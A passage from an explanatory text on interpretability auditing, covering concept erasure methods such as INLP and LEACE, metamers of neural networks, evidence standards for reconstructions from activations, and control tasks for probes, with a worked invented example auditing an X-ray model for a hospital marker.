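For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). A new classifier may still detect the property along another direction, so INLP repeats the step until new classifiers do no better than chance. The later layers then run on the altered activation.

Deleting directions can damage a model whatever information they hold, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, removing information about part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) did far more harm than removing random directions. Removing information about where phrases begin and end did little harm, although probes could read it well.

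INLP often needs dozens of rounds, and each one risks removing other information. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that removes, in a single step, everything a linear classifier could use, while changing the activations as little as possible. Its experiments repeat the part-of-speech test on BERT, again with a random projection for comparison. Removing part-of-speech information had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Linear probes read the part of speech best in earlier layers, so the layer where a property is easiest to read need not be the one where the model depends on it most. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) considers LEACE and a simpler alternative, mean projection, which removes the direction between the average activations of two groups.

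All these methods can produce false positives when the forbidden property is correlated with permitted information. Suppose the hiring model's activation is 1 for a nurse and 0 for an engineer, and contains no other information about sex. The average is 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men. Mean projection removes the difference between these averages, which also removes the occupation. The model's decisions change, and the auditor wrongly concludes that it was using sex, although the activation encoded only occupation. Real attributes can also be hard to separate. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions for race from the CLIP embeddings, a probe's accuracy for gender fell from 94.7% to 68.3%.

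As when measuring retention, the solution is to hold the permitted information fixed. The auditor can estimate the direction from the difference between women and men in the same occupation. In this example, female and male nurses both average 1, and female and male engineers both average 0, so there is nothing to remove and the decisions stay the same.

This test can also miss a model that uses the property. Linear removal leaves behind information that only a nonlinear reader could find, such as whether two numbers in the activation are equal, and the model's later layers may be able to use it because they are nonlinear. If the model's decisions don't change after the removal, the auditor has learned that they don't depend on the linearly readable part of the property at that layer. The model may still use the rest, or it may receive the property through a connection that bypasses the layer.

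## How inverting a network differs from decoding a brain

An auditor can remove a property from an activation and rerun the rest of the network, but a researcher can't do the same with the brain of a volunteer in a scanner. Many warnings about false reconstructions come from brain decoding, and differences like this one affect how well those warnings apply to networks.

| Question | Decoding a brain | Inverting a network |
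|---|---|---|
| Is the encoder known? | No, although researchers can fit a model that predicts scans from pictures | Yes, down to every weight |
| Can a reconstruction be re-encoded? | Only roughly, through a fitted model or by scanning the volunteer again | Yes, exactly |
| How noisy is the signal? | Scans of the same person viewing the same picture vary a lot, so researchers often average several | Usually not at all |
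| How many training pairs exist? | About 8,000 scans per volunteer in Deeprecon and up to 30,000 in NSD | As many as the auditor has pictures and computing time for |
| Can one intervene on the system? | Mostly by changing what the volunteer sees | Yes, by changing any activation and rerunning the later layers |
| What counts as the right answer? | The picture shown, or what the volunteer perceived | What the activation determines about the input |

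The last column assumes that the auditor has the network's weights. An auditor who receives only a file of stored activations cannot run the encoder and is in much the same position as a neuroscientist.

Researchers can intervene on brains in limited ways. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite studies that used artificial networks to design images that steered activity in monkeys' visual cortex. But a new image changes many things in the brain at once, and testing whether a system uses a property requires changing that property alone.

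### The stimulus, the percept and the activation

A brain decoder can be useful because its output departs from what was in front of the person's eyes. In an example from Onoo and colleagues, someone mistakes a rope for a snake. If a decoder reconstructs a snake from that person's brain activity, it is wrong about the stimulus but right about the percept. In a dream there is no stimulus, so the decoder's output can be compared only with the percept.

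In an audit, a reconstruction can match the stimulus and still misrepresent what the activation retains. If the activation retains only a banana's shape, a reconstruction showing a yellow banana overstates what was retained, even if the photographed banana was yellow.

### Which warnings carry over

The warning about priors applies to both network inversion and brain decoding, since they use similar generators. For example, FeatInv and Takagi and Nishimoto's brain decoder both rely on versions of Stable Diffusion. The prior usually matters more in brain decoding, however, because it also has to compensate for noise. Suppose the brightness of pictures has a variance of 1, and a scan measures it with Gaussian noise of the same variance. If brightness is also Gaussian, the best estimate is halfway between the measured brightness and the average. If a noise-free activation records brightness,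 the decoder can ignore the average.

Circular metrics are also a problem for both network inversion and brain decoding. For a network, though, scoring a reconstruction with the encoder used to produce it is a legitimate way to check whether the reconstruction belongs to the preimage. The score becomes circular when someone presents it as evidence that the reconstruction looks like the original.

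Pretrained generators add a risk of leakage. Shirakawa and colleagues point out that CLIP and diffusion models learned from huge collections of internet images, which probably included the public photographs used in NSD. An auditor who tests a network on well-known photographs runs the same risk and can avoid it by using new, unpublished ones.

Output dimension collapse, which confines a linear decoder's predictions to the span of its training examples, is much easier to avoid with a network than with a brain. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so Deeprecon's 1,200 training photographs could span less than 1% of the dimensions. An auditor can run the encoder on millions of photographs, enough to span all the dimensions.

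The photographs also have to be varied. A million more pictures of yellow bananas and red apples would not help a linear decoder predict a green banana, but some pictures of green bananas would. Shirakawa and colleagues warn that nonlinear decoders can also become limited to their training data, perhaps even more easily because they are more flexible. A similar problem may explain why Bordes and colleagues' decoder, trained on ordinary photographs, failed on street maps.

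Conversely, a small set of brain data can be enough if the pictures are simple and varied. Miyawaki and colleagues (2008) showed volunteers 400 random patterns on a grid of 10 by 10 squares and trained separate decoders to predict the contrast at different locations. The grid allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, and by combining the decoders' predictions, they could reconstruct ones that were not in the training data, including letters and crosses.

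An auditor inverting a network often doesn't need the translator, because they already have the activations that a method such as iCNN must predict from a scan. Having the true activations also makes failures easier to diagnose, because a large remaining gap means the search failed. Activations predicted from a scan may not match any picture, so a gap can remain however good the search is.

The auditor again needs a translator if they use a ready-made generator that expects a different kind of input. This translator, which might map the audited network's activations to CLIP features, can lose information or collapse just as a brain decoder's can.

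### The best picture or the signal's contribution

Brain decoding usually aims for the picture most like what the person saw, and a strong prior helps. But an auditor wants to know what an activation retains, and the details that the prior supplies don't show that. A more convincing picture also makes it easier to forget that those details are guesses.

Shirakawa and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why realistic pictures used to be better evidence than they are now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a decoder's pictures are accurate and that accurate pictures always look realistic. If only 5% of the inaccurate ones look realistic, a realistic picture is accurate with probability

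0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.90.

With a modern generator, perhaps 95% of the inaccurate pictures look realistic too. The probability that a realistic picture is accurate then falls to about 0.31, so realism is almost no evidence of accuracy.

Brain decoding and network inversion sometimes share aims. A neuroscientist who asks what one brain area represents has the same problem as the auditor. An auditor who wants to know what a thief could learn from stolen activations should use a strong prior, because the thief would. The auditor must still subtract what the thief could have guessed without the activations.

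### Model metamers

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart. For example, a screen can mix red and green light to match the yellow of a banana. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to artificial networks. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image or sound does. The paper tested whether people also recognise it as the same thing.

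The largest test is by Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They used Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, adjusting random noise in 24,000 steps until its activations at one stage of a network nearly matched a photograph's. They left out the penalties and any other image prior because a prior would make the results look natural whatever the network ignored. They kept a result, called a metamer, only if its activations matched the photograph's much more closely than those of random pairs of pictures matched each other, and if the network put the metamer and the photograph in the same category.

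The experiment used metamers of 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, boats and chairs. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They recognised the original photographs at least about 89% of the time.

For most networks, metamers from the early stages looked like the originals and people recognised them easily. Human recognition fell at later stages, and at the last ones it was close to the 6.25% expected from guessing, with many metamers looking like noise. The networks still recognised these metamers as well as they recognised the photographs. The pattern held for all ten standard image classifiers. Self-supervised networks and two speech-recognition networks showed a similar decline.

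The late activations may still contain enough information to identify the photograph. Suppose one photograph and a billion noise-like images all give the same activation. A search without a prior will almost certainly return noise, but anyone who knows that the input was a photograph can identify it exactly. Metamers show which of all possible inputs give nearly the same activations, whereas an auditor often cares only about realistic inputs. Because the matches are approximate, small differences in the activations might also still distinguish a metamer from its original.

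Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty made AlexNet's metamers easier for people to recognise, though still much harder than photographs. The penalty also made the activations harder to match. With the strongest penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers from an early stage of AlexNet passed the matching test.

### How training changes the result

A network's training affects how recognisable its metamers are. In adversarial training, a network learns to correctly classify pictures with tiny changes designed to make it choose the wrong category. Feather and colleagues found that this made metamers much more recognisable, though those from late stages remained harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect.

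In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021), Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues had already responded to the 2019 study by arguing that the search method also matters. They compared searches with no added term, with a term favouring natural-looking pictures, and with a term favouring pictures unlike the original. People then judged whether each result looked more like the original or like the noise the search started from. Nanda and colleagues also automated this judgement with LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity. The table shows how often results for ResNet-50 were judged closer to the original, using activations from just before its output layer.

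| Training | People, no added term | LPIPS, no added term | LPIPS, natural-looking favoured | LPIPS, unlike the original favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 99.5% | 51% | 46% | 14% |

The 99.5% is consistent with the 2023 results because this test is easier. A badly distorted picture can look more like a photograph of a dog than like random noise, even if nobody would recognise the dog. The last column is partly circular, since the search used LPIPS to make the pictures look different and Nanda and colleagues then used LPIPS to score them. They didn't ask people to judge these pictures, although the examples they show look nothing like the originals.

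Architecture also mattered. Among networks adversarially trained on small photographs, people chose the original in 99% of judgements for DenseNet-121 but only 39% for VGG16, although the two networks classified pictures almost equally well.

Resistance to adversarial changes doesn't fully explain the benefit of adversarial training. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how resistant a network was and how recognisable its metamers were. Networks that predicted brain responses better didn't have significantly more recognisable metamers either. A brain decoder's latent features can therefore be easy to predict from scans and still match many pictures that people can't recognise. This helps explain why iCNN benefits from a pretrained generator.

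### Whose peculiarities the metamers reveal

Other networks also failed to recognise most metamers from the late stages of standard networks, and those they did recognise tended to be ones people recognised too. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) finds that metamers become more recognisable when they have to match several networks at once. These metamers can contain more information than any one of the networks retains. For example, if one network keeps only the sum of two numbers and another keeps only their difference, a sum of 10 and a difference of 6 together identify the pair (8, 2), which neither network could determine alone. An auditor of one network should therefore not use other networks' activations for the same input to improve a reconstruction.

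People may also have peculiarities, but nobody can generate a person's metamers this way, because that would require access to the brain's encoder. The test can therefore find differences that people notice and a network is insensitive to, but not the reverse. Feather and colleagues doubt that such peculiarities are unavoidable in a recognition system, since changes in training greatly reduced them in networks. *MAME*, a more recent method, uses people's perceptual judgements to guide the search for metamers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the original approach to networks that process nodes and the links between them.

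Reznik and colleagues tested adversarially trained classifiers differently. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of four classifiers disagree. For example, one might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to target it.

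The four classifiers' agreement with people had to average 50%, because anyone who agreed with one classifier in a pair disagreed with the other. None of the four did clearly better than the rest, although in simulations where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier agreed with them about 86% of the time. Seventeen other adversarially trained classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Adversarial training therefore doesn't make a network's categories match people's, even if it makes the network's metamers easier to recognise.

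## How to test whether a reconstruction reflects the activation

A reconstruction is evidence that an activation contains some information only if the decoder would have been less likely to produce it without that information. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa use this idea to explain why generative AI has made convincing results much weaker evidence.

### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

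Call a reconstruction "real" if its content comes from the measured signal, and "convincing" if it passes whatever evaluation the researchers have chosen. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of real, given convincing = odds beforehand × Pr(convincing | real) / Pr(convincing | not real)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which Kamitani and Shirakawa use as their measure of evidence. For a competent method, the numerator is often close to 1, so the ratio depends mostly on the denominator. A strong generator raises the denominator because it produces a convincing image whatever signal it receives.

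The same reconstructions can be tested in two ways. If a picture only has to look realistic, perhaps 95% of reconstructions that reflect the activation pass, and so do 90% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a pass raises even odds to only 51% confidence. If the reconstruction has to pick out the right picture from 100 candidates, a real one might succeed 90% of the time and a false one 1% of the time. The ratio is then 0.9/0.01 = 90, so a pass raises even odds to 99% confidence.

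The ratio of 90 would be lower if the test were easier. If the candidates were split equally among four categories and a false reconstruction still showed the right category, it would succeed 4% of the time, and the ratio would drop to 22.5. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore recommend choosing the wrong candidates from the same category as the right one.

An auditor has to define "real" more narrowly. A reconstructed X-ray might be correctly matched to its original among 100 candidates because of the shape of the ribs, even though the decoder invented the hospital's marker in the corner. If the audit is about the marker, "real" has to mean that the marker came from the activation.

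### Selection, leakage and phantom evidence

When a reconstruction matches its target, people tend to overestimate the strength of the evidence because they imagine many other pictures it could have been. This overestimate is called phantom evidence. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's running example, the observer imagines a million possible pictures, but the generator in effect produces only about 50 kinds. A false reconstruction therefore has a 1 in 50 chance of looking right, not one in a million. If a true reconstruction has a 0.9 chance of looking right, the likelihood ratio is 45 instead of 900,000.

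Selection lowers the ratio further. If γ is the chance that one false reconstruction looks convincing, the chance that at least one of m independent attempts does so is

1 − (1 − γ)^m

With γ = 0.02 and 20 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 33%, so reporting only the best attempt cuts the ratio from 45 to 2.7. After about 35 attempts, the chance is about 50%.

Leakage of the right answer into the reconstruction or its score replaces γ with

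(1 − λ)γ + λr

where λ is the degree of leakage and r is the chance that a leaked route makes a false reconstruction look convincing. If λ is 0.1 and r is 1, γ rises from 0.02 to 0.118, and the ratio for a single attempt falls from 45 to 7.6. Correcting for the number of attempts doesn't repair this. The researchers need test data that had no influence on the method.

The total phantom evidence, in bits, is log₂(N × Pr(convincing | not real)), where N is the number of possibilities the observer imagines. With 20 attempts and no leakage, the observer in the running example perceives nearly 20 bits of evidence, of which more than 18 are phantom.

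Successful reconstructions from one generator and one analysis tend to be correlated, so a large set of them is weaker evidence than it seems. If the correlation between them is 0.1, 1,000 reconstructions provide only about as much evidence as 10 independent ones.

### Limits of the framework

The formulas are more useful for finding where evidence is lost than for measuring how much is lost. N depends on what the observer imagines, and nobody can count all the analyses that researchers might have tried. "Not real" also covers several failures, such as a lucky guess from the category or a leak from the test data. Each failure has its own probability, so a reported ratio means little unless the researchers say which one they tested.

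Harder tests can also lower the numerator, the share of real reconstructions that pass. If a strict identification test passed only 10% of real reconstructions and 1% of false ones, the ratio would be 10, not 90. In some fields, researchers also can't remove the target while leaving everything else the same. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge these limits and say that their main example comes from their own earlier research. Network auditors are better placed than most because they can usually edit the input and rerun the encoder.

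### Eight tests in order

The tests below start with the decoder, since a faulty decoder would make the later results hard to interpret.

1. Use a null input. Run the finished decoder on the activation of a different input and compare the result with the original. This catches details that the prior supplies. The null run should repeat every step of the real one, including any selection of the best picture, or it will miss the effects of selection and leakage. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the random seeds fixed and adding a second run with an input from the same category.

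2. Do a recovery check with the true latent features. This catches a generator that replaces correct details with invented ones. If the decoder has no separate generator, the auditor can train one of the same design on an early layer that clearly retains the detail and check that it can draw it.

3. Re-encode the reconstruction. This catches pictures that don't fit the activation. As with SipIt, the tolerance should be less than half the distance between the activations of the inputs it has to separate, here two that differ only in the detail under study.

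4. Hold out whole categories. Train the decoder without one kind of input, then test it on that kind. This catches a decoder that only recognises familiar categories and draws typical examples.

5. Compare matched input pairs. Make two copies of an input that differ only in the detail, and count how often the detail appears in the reconstructions of each. This catches correct guesses from correlated features, like the yellow bananas. The two rates also give the likelihood ratio for that detail.

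6. Score the results with an independent metric. This catches circular scores. The choice of metric can reverse a verdict. In figures that Zhang and colleagues compiled, iCNN's reconstructions of imagined pictures won 66% of comparisons when people judged them but 42% when CLIP did, although guessing would give 50% in both cases.

7. Repeat the test on a randomly initialised encoder. This network has the same architecture but no training, and it needs its own decoder. The comparison catches the mistake of crediting training with information that the architecture passes on anyway.

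8. Intervene on the activation. Remove or change the detail there and rerun the later layers. This catches the mistake of treating retained information as used information.

The matched pairs are the most important test in an audit of one particular detail. The other tests mainly help explain a surprising result from the pairs or rule out a flaw in the procedure.

### An audit of a hospital marker

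Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, show why an auditor might care whether a medical network can identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. They studied chest X-rays from several US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one system but only 1.2% of those from another. Ranking X-rays by hospital system alone would therefore place a random pneumonia case above a random other case 86% of the time. A network trained on both systems ranked such pairs correctly 93% of the time on new X-rays from those systems, but only 82% of the time on X-rays from a third. Zech and colleagues also trained networks to identify the hospital system, and these were right on more than 99.9% of test images from the first two.

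Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a pneumonia detector's encoder retains a small marker that one hospital places in the corner of its X-rays. All the numbers in this example are invented. The auditor takes 200 unmarked X-rays and adds the marker to a copy of each. People then look for the marker in the reconstructions without knowing which ones came from marked X-rays.

| Encoder | Decoder | Marker appears, marked X-rays | Marker appears, unmarked twins | Likelihood ratio |
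|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | First | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Trained | Second | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Untrained | Same design as the first | 85% | 15% | 5.7 |

The second decoder nearly always draws the marker, perhaps because most X-rays in its training data had one. Someone who saw only the reconstructions of marked X-rays would prefer it to the first decoder, since it is right 95% of the time instead of 90%. But it also draws the marker for nearly all the unmarked twins, so its pictures give almost no evidence about whether an X-ray had the marker.

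With the first decoder, the gap between the twins is 80 percentage points, far too large to be chance over 200 pairs. When the auditor shuffles the activations among all 400 X-rays, the marker appears about 50% of the time for both groups, so there is no sign that information about the marker reaches the reconstructions another way. The trained encoder's activation therefore retains the marker.

The auditor can also express the result in bits. Half of the 400 X-rays have the marker, so the uncertainty about it is 1 bit. The first decoder's pictures carry 0.53 bits about the marker, and by the data-processing inequality the activation must contain at least that much. The second decoder's pictures carry less than 0.01 bits, even though they come from the same activation.

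Even with a ratio of 9, an individual reconstruction can be unreliable. If 1% of a hospital's X-rays had the marker, a reconstruction that showed it would be right only about 8% of the time.

### What an untrained encoder retains

The untrained encoder's reconstructions carry 0.39 bits about the marker, nearly three quarters as much as the trained encoder's. Most of the retention therefore doesn't come from training. The remaining difference might not come from training either, because one encoder's activations may be easier to decode than the other's.

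Real untrained networks also retain a lot. He, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, trained decoders for two image classifiers, once with the classifiers' learned weights and once with random ones. For VGG16, a relative of the VGG19 network that iCNN uses, the random version gave better reconstructions, and its advantage grew with depth. This suggests that training had made the deeper layers discard detail that doesn't help with classification. For AlexNet, the two versions differed very little at the layer they compared. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) showed that a search could also recover photographic detail from all the convolutional layers of an untrained VGG network.

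Other tools give similar results on language models. In one comparison in *SAEBench* (2025), probes were 94% accurate on a trained model and 84% accurate on one with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, a standard score for how well a written description fits a feature was about as high for random transformers as for trained ones. But the features in random transformers tended to respond to only one or a few specific tokens, while those in the later layers of trained transformers were often less tied to particular tokens. An auditor who finds similar scores for a trained and an untrained network should therefore check whether both scores arise in the same way.

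### Erasing the marker

To test whether the detector uses the marker, the auditor applies mean projection to remove the marker direction, which is the difference between the average activations of the marked X-rays and of their twins. Comparing twins holds the permitted information fixed. When the auditor reruns the later layers in this invented audit, 1.1% of diagnoses change. Removing each of 200 random directions in turn changes between 0.6% and 1.7% of diagnoses, so removing the marker direction has no more effect than removing a random one.

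A result in *Amnesic Probing* shows how much the comparison with random directions can matter. To erase grammatical relations between words, the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 12%, so most of the damage came from the number of dimensions removed. More precise methods reduce this problem. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* found that random deletions did more harm than the original method in two of three cases, but this never happened with mean projection or LEACE.

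The comparison needs more than one random direction. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that the effects of random deletions varied so much that a single draw could, by chance, make a relevant property look irrelevant. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) adds another control, which is to shuffle the labels before working out which directions to erase.

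The erasure can still miss a marker that the detector uses. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied image classifiers that rely on visual cues such as the background behind a bird. They ran each classifier on an image and on a matched copy without the cue. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. They measured

W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score for the copy)

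W is 1 if the replacement undoes the whole effect of the cue and 0 if it undoes none of it. W was high in early layers but collapsed in later ones because the cue's influence had spread beyond its original location, although the cue was still affecting the prediction. An auditor who erased only the marker's corner of a late layer might therefore find no effect and wrongly conclude that the detector does not use the marker. Erasing the marker direction at every position, and repeating this at several layers, makes that mistake less likely.

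The auditor can also compare the detector's diagnoses for the twins without using the activations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used a similar test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, on networks that estimate age from X-rays of hands. They made some networks depend on a hospital tag by pasting it onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. They then added the tag to images that a network had placed in other age groups and measured how often its answer switched to the pre-puberty group. They counted a network as relying on the tag if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if less than 10%.

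From the reconstructions and the erasure, the auditor can conclude that the activation retains the marker, that an untrained encoder would retain most of it too, and that the audit found no sign that diagnoses depend on the linearly readable part of it at this layer. To conclude that the detector never uses the marker, the auditor would also need to find, at least, that the diagnoses for the twins almost never differ. Even then, the detector might recognise the hospital in another way, such as from the settings of its X-ray machines.

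### When a probe is cheaper

If the auditor already knows which property to look for and has labelled examples, it usually takes less work to test whether the activations retain that property with a probe. In the X-ray audit, one could train a linear classifier on the activations of some of the twins and test it on the rest, without generating any pictures. The probe might also be more sensitive, because a decoder trained to reduce the average pixel error is penalized little for getting a tiny marker wrong.

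Reconstruction is worth the extra work when the auditor wants to know what a picture would reveal, for instance whether someone who stole the activations could recognise a patient's face. It can also suggest properties that nobody had thought to test, which is valuable because unknown shortcuts are hard to find. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to assess networks using several explanation methods, and none of the methods enabled them to detect a misleading signal they hadn't been told about. The study didn't include reconstructions, so these might do better or worse. A reasonable approach is to look through reconstructions for suspicious details, then test each one with matched pairs and a probe.

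Like a decoder, a probe can learn a prior, such as the usual colour of bananas, so it needs matched pairs just as much. It can also go wrong by memorising the answers.

### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one random tag for all its occurrences, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. Because ELMo's activations don't encode these random tags, a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

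| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real task, but the largest can learn random tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence of what information ELMo extracted from context.

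Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings. A linear probe was almost as accurate on this network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo. Accuracy alone would suggest that training added almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang think that the probe relied less on recognising individual words in ELMo than in the untrained network, and more on information that ELMo had learned.

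Someone auditing an X-ray model could run a similar control by giving each patient a random label and training the probe to predict it from some of that patient's X-rays. If the probe then predicts the labels of the same patients' other X-rays, it can recognise patients, and the auditor should test for the marker only on patients whose X-rays were not used to train it.

Control tasks have drawn several objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control task, so the control is unlike real language and rewards pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe looked like the least selective in the comparison because it reached 74% on random tags, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum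 Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. This penalises memorisation without requiring researchers to tune the probe with a control task.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they must have detected more than position. If most marked X-rays came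 from one hospital, an auditor could likewise shuffle the marker labels within each hospital to check whether the probe detects the marker and not just the hospital.
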